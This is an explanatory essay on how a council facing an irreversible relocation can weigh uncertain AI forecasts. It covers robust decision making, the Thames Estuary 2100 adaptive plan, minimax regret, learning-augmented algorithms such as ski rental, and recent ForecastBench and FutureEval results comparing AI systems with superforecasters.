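Other economists are less confident. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when expected scientific progress should lead people to act earlier to prevent the damage that using some goods may cause later. For small risks, the answer depends on whether people's prudence (their tendency to save more when the future is uncertain) is more than twice their aversion to risk. Narain and colleagues reply that this condition is sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary. In a separate chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis, because the wish to pass on more wealth to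 an uncertain future can complicate it.

If the council moves people street by street and simply adds up its losses over the years, the town's choice is closer to the farmland example, and the council should move fewer streets now if it expects to learn more. If it is deciding how much to put into a relocation fund, it is more like the saver, and might reasonably put in less because it expects better forecasts to help it waste less money later.

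### Waiting for a better forecaster

Under the irreversibility effect, the chance that next year's AI forecaster will be better is a reason for a council to hesitate over this year's forecast. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) argues similarly that the prospect of better research on tropical forests is itself a reason to conserve more forest now, even though the research may show that the forest is worth less than people think. AI forecasters have improved quickly on general tests, and this progress seems to raise the value of waiting too.

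Improvement in AI forecasts strengthens the case for waiting if it applies to the question at hand. At half trust, the council's expected loss from waiting was 75 − 47a, where a is the chance that next year's answer is right. If a rises from 75% to 85%, the loss falls from about 39.8 to 35.1, and a marginal case for waiting becomes a fairly clear one.

But a better model working from the same records may not be much more accurate about this particular wall. If the uncertainty is about foundations that nobody has inspected, the council will probably learn more by sending engineers to look at them than by using a new model. The council also needs a way to tell whether the new model is good enough at judging sea walls to be trusted. Without one, it will face the same problem in a year, having spent 5 and risked a flood.

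The new information must also be able to change the decision. Graham-Tomasi's 1985 paper notes that if a planner could never discover that an early decision had been wrong, the prospect of learning more should not affect that decision. A council that would relocate whether the next model's forecast was 70% or 90% gains nothing by waiting for that forecast.

The more serious objection is that there will always be a next model. Suppose the council waits a year at half trust and learns only that the wall is still standing. If a doomed wall is equally likely to fail in each of the ten years, the expected loss from waiting one more year for a definite answer is now about 27, not counting the 5 the council has already spent, against 40 for moving. Waiting looks slightly better than it did the year before, so a council that always expects an answer next year will keep waiting. After five years,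 there is a 25% chance that the sea has already destroyed the town, and the council may have spent 25 on temporary barriers. It would have moved at the start if it had known that no answer was coming.

Each annual decision in this sequence is correct given what the council expects to learn, so the expectation must be wrong. The council should lower it each time a promised answer fails to arrive. Instead of waiting in the general hope that forecasting will improve, it could also name the study it is waiting for and set a date on which it will decide regardless. This is a simple form of the preset triggers that some planners build into long-term plans.

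## The case for plans that work in many futures

A council deciding whether to wait still needs predictions of how likely the wall is to fail, how soon, and how much a year of study will reveal. Planners who work on deep uncertainty would start instead with a plan, such as staying put for now, and look for the conditions in which it goes badly. They would then change the plan to cope with those conditions and consult forecasts about any remaining doubts.

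Robert Lempert of RAND is one of the main advocates of this approach. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he argues that experts usually inform policy by predicting the future, and that this often undermines trust and hinders good decisions when the systems involved are complex and deeply uncertain. In a chapter on climate policy, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he says the quest for predictions is sometimes dangerous.

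A prediction can make a decision worse, even though a council is free to ignore it. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history of how the UN's climate panel has handled uncertainty, describes how. If the case for a policy rests on an agreed forecast, the experts who recommend the policy have a reason to sound more confident than their evidence allows. Opponents can then attack the forecast, and the debate shifts from what to do to who is right about the future. Better AI forecasts would reduce the errors but might leave these incentives in place.

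Most of the studies that forecast the Channel Tunnel's passenger numbers did not account for competition from budget airlines and price cuts by ferry companies. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it still had not carried as many passengers as forecast. An investor who had asked what would make the tunnel lose money, instead of how many people would use it, might have considered how the ferry companies would respond.

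### Robust decision making

Lempert's method, robust decision making, has four main steps:

1. Planners and the people affected agree on what would count as success and propose one or more plans.
2. A computer model runs each plan through a large number of simulated futures, which differ in their assumptions about the world, about how the system works and sometimes about what people value.
3. An algorithm searches the results for the combinations of conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds. Planners call this scenario discovery.
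4. Planners revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

Each simulation shows what would happen if a set of assumptions were true. Planners look at many sets, so they don't have to treat any one simulation as a prediction. The method can be applied to policy as well as to dams and sea walls. Lempert's chapter uses it to look for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

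Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes how Casey Brown and colleagues started from the plan in a simple example based on Boston's water supply. The initial plan, to leave the reservoirs as they were, would count as adequate if the city had at least a 95% chance of meeting all its water demand in any given year. Brown's team modelled how this chance depended on average rainfall and temperature, then worked backwards to find the climates in which it would fall below 95%. This divided all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough", so the city needed climate scientists only to judge how likely a "too dry" climate was.

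The usual method would have started with a detailed regional climate forecast. Helgeson points out that this is slow and expensive, and that the forecast may be most accurate about things that don't matter to the decision. If it is also overconfident, planners will design for too narrow a range of futures.

The council of the invented town could test its plan to wait a year in the same way. It doesn't know the probability that the wall will fail within ten years, p, or the chance that a doomed wall will fail during the first year, r. In the earlier example r was 10%, but the council may have no good evidence for that. With r left open, the expected loss from waiting is

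5 + p(40 + 60r)

Waiting is worse than moving now whenever this exceeds 40. If half of doomed walls fail in the first year, that happens when p is above 50%, and if all of them do, it happens when p is above 35%. If p is below 35%, waiting is better whatever the value of r. Waiting is therefore the worse choice when failure is both likely and early, which a council could miss if it considered only how likely failure was.

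The fourth step is to fix the weakness. Suppose the council can spend 10 instead of 5 on temporary barriers, and the stronger barriers will keep the sea out for the whole year even if the wall fails. Waiting then has an expected loss of 10 + 40p, which no longer depends on r. At half trust, where p is 50%, this is 30. The original plan would lose 28 if r is 10% and 34 if r is 30%. The revised plan is slightly worse if the council's first guess about r was right, and better if the wall is more fragile than the council thought. Planners would call it more robust.

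### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

A plan can also cope with many futures by changing as events unfold. In an adaptive pathway, planners choose some actions now and decide in advance what would make them take others. They choose what to monitor (signposts) and the value of each signpost at which the next action starts (triggers). They also work out when each option will stop being available, so they don't lose one by accident.

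London's flood defences are a well-known case. They include the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that closes to keep storm tides out of the city. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a plan, Thames Estuary 2100, that benefits 1.42 million people and protects £321 billion of residential property. The agency, which manages flood risk in England, checks indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. According to the London Climate Change Partnership (2021), the plan includes pathways that could cope with more than four metres of sea level rise.

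Its triggers are physical measurements. The partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists three from the original 2012 plan:

| Action | When it must be complete |
|---|---|
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | Before the barrier closes an average of 50 times a year |
| Raise the walls downstream, first stage | Before the extreme water level at Southend exceeds 5.24 m |
| Improve or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream walls again | Before the extreme water level at the barrier exceeds 6.5 m |

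The "extreme" level is one that the water has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year. It is measured from the standard British baseline for heights. Closures are limited to 50 because engineers need time to maintain the gates. With higher walls upstream, the agency could let more high tides through and close the barrier less often.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out seven options, including improving the existing barrier, building a new one further downstream and letting marshes store floodwater. The agency intends to choose one by 2040 and have it working by 2070. Until then it needs the right to use land for all seven, because demand for land in the estuary is high and an option is lost if someone builds on its site. After the upstream walls have been raised twice, by about 50 cm each time, raising them again would change the riverside too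 much. The agency therefore expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120, whichever option it chooses.

If sea level rises faster than expected, the agency brings the deadlines forward but keeps the wall height planned for each stage. A wrong forecast of the rate therefore does less harm than if the agency had built one wall for the sea level it expected in 2100.

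The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the first full review, in 2023, brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for choosing a long-term option from 2050 to 2040. The agency had favoured two of the long-term options in 2012, but by 2023 the costs and benefits of all of them looked much closer, so it kept them all open. It could not have used that finding if it had committed to one of its two favourites in 2012.

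Forecasts still matter a great deal to this plan, because large works take decades and the agency must start them long before the water reaches the trigger. The barrier closed 74 times in the 2010s, or about seven times a year, according to e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*. Someone watching only the closures would have seen no reason to hurry. The agency moved its 2065 deadline because of simulations, which Brand and Haigh describe in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. Their tool simulates many possible combinations of sea level, storm surges, river flow and long tidal cycles, and counts how often the barrier would close in each.

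Even the revised dates may be too late. Greenwich Wire (2026) reported in August that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers that London may need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than expected. The engineering body IET put the cost at £20 billion or more. The plan allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, so the agency would have to choose by 2030 to have a new barrier by 2060, and should have chosen in 2020 to have one by 2050. The agency may still make up the time by building faster or by using the existing barrier less. But a trigger is only useful if it leaves enough time to act, and someone has to forecast how much time that is.

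The invented town has the same problem. If relocating takes three years, a trigger such as "move when the wall shifts by five centimetres" helps only if the wall will stand for at least three more years after shifting that far.

### Comparing plans without probabilities

Planners who will not assign probabilities to possible futures need another way to compare plans. Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. It then measures how wrong the estimate can be before each plan falls short of that result.

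Suppose the council estimates a 50% chance of failure, keeps r at 10% and will accept an expected loss of up to 35. Waiting a year stays within that limit until the probability of failure reaches 65%, so the estimate can be 15 percentage points too low. Moving now has a loss of 40, which is always over the limit. If the council raises the limit to 40, moving now meets it at any probability, while waiting meets it only up to 76%. The ranking of the two options therefore depends on how much loss the council will accept. It also depends on the starting estimate, which is a problem when people distrust that estimate. At the AI forecast's 80%, waiting has an expected loss of 41.8, which exceeds the limit of 40 even if the forecast is right.

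Minimax regret is a rule for choosing a plan without a best estimate of the future. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best available plan in that future. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

In one future the town's defences hold, and in another they fail. Staying is best if they hold, with a loss of 0, and relocating is best if they fail, with a loss of 40. Waiting leads to a loss of 5 if they hold and an average loss of 51 if they fail, which includes the 10% chance that the sea destroys the town during the year.

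| Regret | Defences hold | Defences fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate now | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Stay | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait a year | 5 | 11 | 11 |

Waiting wins easily, and the council has used neither the AI forecast nor the base rate.

### Who draws the futures

The usual objection is that such results depend on how the analyst divides up the future, and the town bears this out. "Defences fail" combines two quite different events. If the wall fails after the waiting year, a council that waited has lost 45. If it fails during the year, the council has lost 105. Treating these as separate futures changes the answer:

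| Regret | Defences hold | Fail later | Fail during the year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate now | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Stay | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait a year | 5 | 5 | 65 | 65 |

Relocating now wins and waiting comes last, although nothing about the wall has changed.

Adding a fourth future can change the best plan again. Suppose the old defences would have held, but the sea floods the new site, causing a further loss of 100. Relocating then has a regret of 140, and staying becomes the best of the three plans because its largest regret is 60.

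The ranking can also depend on which plans are available. With three futures, the largest regret is smaller for staying than for waiting. If the government rules out an immediate move, the largest regret falls to 55 for staying and 5 for waiting, so waiting ranks higher. It seems strange that removing an option the council was not comparing should reverse its ranking of the other two.

Planners reply that they would look at the plans before dividing the futures. Searching for what makes waiting fail leads directly to early failure, so the second table is the natural one and the first hides the plan's main weakness. The first table also contains a probability, since its average of 51 depends on the 10% chance of early failure. The two tables disagree mostly because only the first uses that figure. If the council trusts the 10%, it has good reason to use it.

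According to Helgeson, scientists can give more believable probabilities for a few broad groups of futures than for many narrow ones, but each broad group contains a mixture of outcomes. A grouping that suits one plan may also be a poor fit for another. The timing of the wall's failure, for example, makes no difference to the plans to stay or relocate.

Another reply is to involve more people and sample more widely. In his chapter, Lempert calls for "deliberation with analysis", in which the people affected help decide what the models should test. Residents may know that the new site floods in wet winters even if the engineers have never visited it. Simulating thousands of futures also makes the result less dependent on the few that an analyst thought of.

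Even with wide sampling, the analyst's choices still affect the result. Suppose the council tests its original plan to wait against an even spread of futures, with p and r each ranging from 0 to 100%. Waiting is worse than moving now in about 47% of them. If engineers can rule out values of r above 30%, the share falls to about 28%. Neither figure is the probability that waiting is worse, though the council might easily read it that way.

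The most convincing reply is to improve the plan. Waiting behind the stronger barriers has a regret of 10 in every future considered so far, so it comes out best whether the analyst uses two, three or four futures. If a plan does well however the analyst defines the futures, the council doesn't have to decide how to define them.

Somebody can always think of another future. If the stronger barriers also fail, that plan costs 110 and has a regret of 70. If the council includes this future, relocating is again the best choice, provided the new site is safe. Excluding it means judging it too unlikely to matter, which is a judgment about probability. Stakeholders and computers can help the council notice a possibility, but someone still has to decide whether to take it seriously.

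### Where an AI forecast fits

Planners can use an AI forecast as one scenario among several. The council could test each plan at the AI forecast of 80% and at the base rate of 20%. If r is 10%, waiting a year is the best plan at 20%, and at 80% it costs only 1.8 more than moving now. Across this range, the largest regret, or extra cost compared with the best plan, is 1.8 for waiting, 25.8 for relocating and 40 for staying. Waiting still does best on this measure if r is 30%, with a largest regret of 11.4. The council can therefore choose a plan without settling its trust weight.

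A forecast can also be a signpost. The council might ask for a new one every year and start preparing to move if the probability rises above some level. Preparations are easier to undo than a move, so a false alarm would be less serious. Making the forecast the trigger for the move itself would be riskier, because the council would then be relying on it as heavily as if there were no adaptive plan. A new version of the model could also raise the forecast from 60% to 80% even if the wall were no weaker than the year before. Measurements of the wall's movement would be a better trigger, though a rising forecast might be a reason to measure more often.

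The Thames plan uses forecasts in both large and small decisions. The Environment Agency forecasts each tide to decide whether to close the barrier, and when it is unsure it closes it as a precaution. A single unnecessary closure does little harm, but many use up the time available for maintenance. The agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* therefore includes a target to make tidal forecasts more accurate by 2030. Operators make these decisions often, so they can learn from their mistakes, and AI weather models could be valuable.

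Replacing the barrier is a much rarer decision, and the agency is careful about letting it depend on better forecasts. Its planners use Brand and Haigh's tool to test what would happen if forecasts improve less than they hope. The agency has also found that storing floodwater on the marshes would work only with more reliable flood forecasts than it has now, and it will look into this before choosing an option. Other institutions could also treat the quality of future forecasts as a separate uncertainty.

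The third use of AI is to generate stress tests. RAND describes the computer in these methods as a "prosthesis for the imagination" and suggests that AI could help in that role. A council might ask a language model for fifty ways the relocation could go wrong, then have engineers and residents discard the implausible ones. This requires much less trust than relying on a probability, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes and a good one is useful even if the model is poorly calibrated.

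A model trained on past disasters may, however, leave out kinds that have never happened, and a long list can give the impression that nothing is missing. Under minimax regret, a single far-fetched future can also decide the result, so a system that readily invents disasters could push the council towards whichever plan happens to do well in them. The council can avoid this by using the list to improve its plans rather than to build a regret table.

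### The price of preparing for many futures

Governments have used these methods for some large decisions. The paper on the climate panel cites as successes a study of the Colorado River by a US federal agency and seven states, flood planning in New Zealand and the Netherlands, and a review of Costa Rica's climate targets. But researchers at RAND and the Dutch institute Deltares, where much of this work began, helped write the paper. Widespread use also does not prove that these plans will turn out better than plans based on predictions, and in many cases nobody will know for decades whether they did.

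The methods are also expensive. Someone has to build a model, run it many times and bring the affected people together to argue about the results. Adaptive plans need monitoring for as long as they last, and keeping options open can conflict with other uses of the land. The Environment Agency's two search areas for a new Thames barrier cover 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, in an estuary where many others want to build. The agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan at about £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100, around 50% more than the 2012 estimate. Most of that would pay for defences London needs anyway, so the total doesn't measure the cost of flexibility.

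Even supporters accept that the full analysis is not always worthwhile. It helps most when the uncertainty is deep, when planners have many possible actions to combine, and when the system is too complicated for experts to predict a plan's results by intuition. A small council choosing among three options for a single wall might get most of the benefit by spending an afternoon asking what would make each option fail.

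A more basic objection is that these methods can waste good information. Suppose engineers have inspected the wall thoroughly and put the chance of failure at 2%. Staying then has an expected loss of 2. Under minimax regret with three futures, the council would still relocate, at a loss of 40, because the rule gives an unlikely failure as much influence as a likely one. Anyone who goes by expected value would call this absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

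Robust decision making does not require such a rule, however. Planners can find the conditions in which a plan fails and then ask how likely those conditions are, as in the Boston example. For the town, with r at 10%, moving now is better than waiting only if the probability of failure is above 76%. A forecaster may be able to judge whether it is above 76% without knowing whether the true figure is 20% or 50%.

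Climate scientists have long argued about whether to give probabilities at all. When the UN panel published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000, some researchers pressed it to say which were most likely. The scenario writers refused, arguing that probabilities would mislead because technology and society are so hard to predict and because people respond to forecasts about themselves. Critics reply that readers will assign probabilities anyway, and will do it less well than the experts would have.

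A council with an AI forecast faces the same choice, and choosing wrongly can increase its expected loss. Suppose the 80% is correct and r is 30%. A council that treats the forecast as just one scenario will wait, because waiting has the smallest maximum regret when r is between 20% and 80%. Its expected loss is then 51.4, compared with 40 if it had believed the forecast and moved.

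## The case for limiting the damage a wrong forecast can do

In that example the council lost 11.4 by giving a correct forecast too little weight. If it had believed the forecast and the wall had held, it would have paid 40 for nothing. Computer scientists who study "algorithms with predictions" look for rules that limit both kinds of loss. Most of these researchers assume nothing about the forecaster's accuracy. They choose in advance how far to follow the forecast, then prove a limit on how badly the decision can turn out, both when the forecast is exactly right and when it is as wrong as possible.

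Both results are usually ratios of the decision-maker's cost to the ideal cost, meaning the cost to someone who knew the future, so lower is better. Consistency is the highest this ratio can be when the forecast is exact. The worst-case guarantee, which the technical papers call "robustness", is the highest it can be no matter how wrong the forecast is.

A trust parameter between 0 and 1, written λ, sets the balance between them. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), uses the convention that a smaller λ means more trust. Unlike the trust weight w, λ is not a probability.

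### Renting or buying skis

The field's standard example is a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day. Buying them costs 100, and the skier cannot return them. A skier who knew the season's length would buy on the first day if it were longer than 100 days and otherwise rent throughout, so the lowest possible cost is the smaller of 100 and the number of days.

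Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. At worst the season ends that day, and the skier has paid 199 instead of 100, or almost twice the ideal.

Manish Purohit and colleagues published a rule in 2018 that uses a forecast:

- if the forecast is for 100 days or more, buy at the start of day 100 × λ
- if it is for a shorter season, buy at the start of day 100/λ, should the season last that long

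When λ is 0.5, these are day 50 and day 200. The worst cases are easy to check by hand:

| Forecast | Worst season for the skier | Skier pays | Ideal cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, and right | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long, but wrong | Ends on day 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short, and right | Any | 1 a day | 1 a day | 1 |
| Short, but wrong | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

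The skier therefore pays at most 1.5 times the ideal if the forecast is right and 3 times if it is wrong. A skier who trusts the forecast more might set λ at 0.1 and buy on day 10 or day 1,000, which changes the limits to 1.1 and 11. In general, the limits are 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ.

Smaller forecast errors do less harm. At λ = 0.5, the ratio of the skier's cost to the ideal cost is at most 1.5 plus twice the error as a share of the ideal cost. If the forecast is for 100 days and the season lasts 80, that limit is 2. The skier actually pays 149 when the ideal cost is 80, a ratio of about 1.86.

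The rule adds needless risk after a short forecast. If the forecast is right, the season ends before day 100, so planning to buy on day 100 costs nothing extra, and it cuts the worst case from 3 to 2. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, found that standard rules for several problems have similar faults because their designers looked only at the worst result over all possible forecasts. The paper's own rules also do as well as possible for the particular forecast the user receives.

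The council of the invented town would be in the skier's position if it could pay for safety by the year. Suppose the national government has promised to rebuild the sea wall, but nobody knows when it will finish. Until then, the council can use the stronger barriers for 10 a year or relocate the town for 40. If an AI forecasts that the wall will take at least four years, the council following the rule with λ = 0.5 would use the barriers for one year and relocate at the start of the second, paying 50 in total. That is 1.25 times the ideal cost if the forecast is right. In the worst case, the government finishes after two years and the council has paid 2.5 times the ideal cost.

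If the forecast is for less than four years, the council should use the barriers for three years and move at the start of the fourth. This costs at most 1.75 times the ideal amount. Whatever the forecast, the council has a fixed date for moving.

### The limit on any rule

A better rule would guarantee a cost of at most 1.5 times the ideal when the forecast is right and at most twice the ideal when it is wrong. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give a short proof that no rule can do this unless it involves chance. Suppose the forecast is 200 days, and a skier wants to pay at most 1.5 times the ideal if it is right.

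1. The ideal cost of a 200-day season is 100, so the skier can spend at most 150. Renting throughout would cost 200, so they have to buy at some point.
2. Buying at the start of day t costs t − 1 in rent plus 100, so t can be no later than 51.
3. The season may end on the day they buy. If that is day 51, they have paid 150 when renting would have cost 51, a ratio of 2.94. If they buy earlier, the ratio is higher.

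As skis get more expensive, this limit approaches 3, which the rule already achieves. Ignoring the forecast gives 2 in both cases, and a skier can improve on the first figure only by worsening the second.

Picking the purchase day at random can improve consistency for the same worst-case guarantee. If that guarantee is γ, Wei and Zhang show that consistency can be no better than γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)), and a known rule essentially reaches this limit when skis are expensive. For γ = 3, the limit is about 1.22, compared with 1.5 without randomization. But these figures are averages over the random choice, and someone who buys only once may get a bad day.

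*Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) describes a similar limit for energy buyers who pay a peak charge on top of the price. To come closer to the ideal result when the advice is right, they have to make more of the early purchases it recommends, and so they can do worse if it is wrong.

### When a tiny error does all the damage

Forecasts are rarely exact or completely wrong, and a rule with the best possible performance guarantees for those two cases can do very badly in between. One-way trading shows this most clearly. A seller sees one price at a time, always between 1 and 100, and can sell any part of an asset but cannot buy it back. When trading ends, the seller must sell whatever is left at the last price, which may be 1. The seller has a forecast of the highest price.

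*Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021) worked out the best trade-off between consistency and the worst-case guarantee for this problem. *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved that every rule with that trade-off is brittle, meaning that an arbitrarily small forecast error can reduce the result to the worst-case guarantee.

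To do as well as possible when the forecast is exact, the seller must save as much of the asset as they can for the predicted peak, selling only the minimum that the worst-case guarantee requires before then. If the price falls just before reaching that peak, they have sold only that minimum and must sell the rest at a price of 1.

In one of Elenter and colleagues' tests, the forecast peak price was 67.8, and the selling rule guaranteed at least a quarter of the highest price actually reached. If the price rises to 67.7, almost exactly as forecast, and then collapses, the seller can end up with about 17, less than the nearly 19 they could have guaranteed by ignoring the forecast.

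Someone searching a long road for an object without knowing which way it lies can have the same problem. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) examines a search rule with the best trade-off, in which the searcher goes exactly as far as the predicted spot and then turns back. In one version, the searcher walks at most 3 times the distance to the object if the forecast is exact. If the object is one step past the predicted spot, the searcher turns back just short of it, searches the other direction and returns, which can bring the total to about 9 times the distance, no better than the best plan without a forecast.

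Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Say how much error to tolerate.** Elenter and colleagues let the seller specify the result they need for each size of error. In a test with 100 simulated price histories, they asked for good results whenever the forecast was within 10% of the true peak. The new rule did 20 to 50% better than the brittle one when the peak fell short of the forecast and 10 to 20% worse when it exceeded it. The average improvement was 22%. The brittle rule also failed in this way on real Bitcoin prices, and the new one did not.
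- **Overshoot at random.** Benomar and Perchet have the searcher go a random distance past the predicted spot. With a moderate amount of randomness, an exact forecast leads to a walk of up to 4 times the distance on average instead of 3. If the object is 1% further away than predicted, the average is still below 4.3.
- **Remove sudden jumps from the rule.** Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, considered a seller who has to sell everything at once, as with a house. They found a rule that keeps the best trade-off without being brittle.

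For the house seller, with prices again between 1 and 100, the best trade-offs are pairs of ratios that multiply to 100, such as 10 and 10 or 5 and 20. Two rules with ratios of 5 and 20 can still behave very differently. Suppose the forecast peak is 18. Under one rule, the seller holds out for 18 and gets only 1 if the price stops at 17.9 and then collapses. Under Benomar, Croissant and colleagues' rule, the seller accepts the first price above about 7, so a small miss does no harm. Anyone choosing a rule for a permanent decision should therefore ask how it performs when the forecast is slightly wrong, since that is the most likely case.

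### What the guarantees leave out

A ratio is a poor measure of catastrophe because it doesn't show the size of the loss. At λ = 0.1, a skier who buys on day 10 of a ten-day season pays 10.9 times the ideal cost, but only 99 more than necessary. At λ = 0.5, a skier who waits until day 200 to buy pays 2.99 times the ideal cost, which is 199 more than necessary. The second ratio is much lower, but the loss is about twice as large. If the losses were lives, a guarantee of at most three times the unavoidable deaths might not be reassuring.

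Ratios also fail when the ideal cost is zero, as it is in the town's original choice if the wall holds. Any spending on relocation then makes the ratio infinite. The council could limit the extra cost instead, but if it must move everyone or no one, it can only follow the forecast or reject it. It has more options if it can move part of the town. Suppose costs change in proportion to the share of the town that moves. If the council moves 75%, it pays 30 more than the ideal if the wall holds and 15 more if the wall fails. Moving 60% makes both figures 24 and is the minimax regret choice.

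The worst case is also only the worst within the mathematical model. The guarantees hold however wrong the forecast is, but they can fail if the model's assumptions are wrong. The seller's guarantee assumes that the price never falls below 1, and the council's assumes that the temporary barriers never fail.

The theory does not determine what λ should be. Users can adjust λ over time when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly, such as when to charge electric cars or power down idle computer chips. A council moving a town cannot do this because it makes the decision only once.

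*Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) replaces the single λ with the forecaster's stated probability in each case. If the probability of a season longer than 100 days is 80% or less, the skier ignores the forecast and rents for 100 days before buying. At 90% they rent for about 33 days, and at 99% for about 10. With a calibrated forecaster, the average ratio is at most 1.8.

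A forecaster who is wrongly certain can still do unlimited damage under this rule, because the skier buys immediately. If the skier allows for errors of 10 percentage points in the stated probabilities, the worst-case guarantee is about 4.3, but average performance is somewhat worse. The skier still needs evidence that the forecaster is nearly calibrated for seasons like this one, just as the council does for sea walls.

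Most of the theorems also require a forecast with a precise meaning. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (2026) notes that analysts have no standard way to decide what a prediction should represent, and that the choice can change the best achievable result. Free text from a language model is even harder to use. If the model gives a number of days, the skier can put it into the rule and keep the worst-case guarantee, which holds for any number. But there is no agreed way to measure the error in two pages of advice about whether to buy. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, someone would have to define how the text becomes an input to the rule, then prove a new guarantee that allows for mistakes in that step.

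### Choosing among rules with the same guarantee

A worst-case guarantee usually leaves many rules to choose from. If a skier will accept paying up to 5 times the ideal cost, they can buy skis on any day from 25 to 400. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, propose three ways to choose within such a range. Two of them measure how far a rule falls short of the best result possible under the same guarantee with knowledge of the future. The user can minimise either the largest shortfall, giving more weight to the errors they care about most, or the average shortfall.

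The third uses conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the results over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. A smaller share leads to more cautious choices, and a share that includes every case gives the ordinary average.

In simulations of the skiing problem, rules based on the average shortfall or conditional value-at-risk had average ratios of 1.34 to 1.37, compared with 1.68 to 2.22 for three earlier rules. In the problem of selling an asset all at once, minimising the largest shortfall gave an average ratio of about 4.4 and an average profit of 16. A rule based on the worst 90% of cases raised the average profit to 36, but its average ratio was 9.8. The simulations kept the true outcome within the range of error that the rules allowed for, so they do not show how the rules perform when a forecaster is worse than expected.

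The town's decision also depends on what share of the worst cases the council considers. At half trust, waiting a year behind the original barriers costs 5 in 50% of cases, 45 in 45% and 105 in the remaining 5%. Waiting still costs less on average than moving now, which costs 40, but in the worst tenth of cases it costs an average of 75. The council should move now if it considers only the worst 65% of cases or a smaller share.

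This calculation needs a probability of failure, which the worst-case approach was meant to avoid. The council can rely less on that number by first ruling out plans whose worst case it cannot accept. If it will not risk losing more than 60, it can neither stay nor wait behind the original barriers. It can still relocate for 40 or wait behind the stronger barriers, which costs at most 50 if they hold. The forecast then matters only for choosing between these two. Waiting costs 10 + 40p on average, so the council should relocate if it puts the probability of failure above 75%. If the forecast is wrong, the council's losses will still be within its limit.

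## Do good forecasting scores carry over to irreversible decisions?

A council that has capped its losses still needs to know how good its forecaster is, because it uses the forecast to decide whether to move or wait. The best AI systems now do about as well as skilled people on two public tests of forecasting world events. How much this should raise the council's trust weight depends on how closely the test questions resemble the council's own.

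### The ForecastBench results

ForecastBench is a test in which forecasters give probabilities for yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are "dataset questions", generated by software from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The rest are "market questions", taken from websites where people bet on events or forecast them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, considers market questions the better test of human-like skill. Market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas dataset questions favor looking up figures and calculating base rates, which machines do well.

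AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026. By July, a system from Cassi AI also ranked above them on market questions, and the institute described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-value for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind was about 0.15.

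On the benchmark's index, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. In October, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning.

### The FutureEval results

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a separate test called FutureEval, for which it collects new human forecasts each season. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with the combined forecasts of ten professionals, whose answers it hides from the bots. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson gives the series so far:

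| Season | Bot team's score per question | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer 2026 result had a p-value of 0.935, so it is almost no evidence that the professionals were better. They still held the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, down from the top nine in the spring. The size of the bot team also matters, since a team of all 274 bots did far worse than a team of the top ten.

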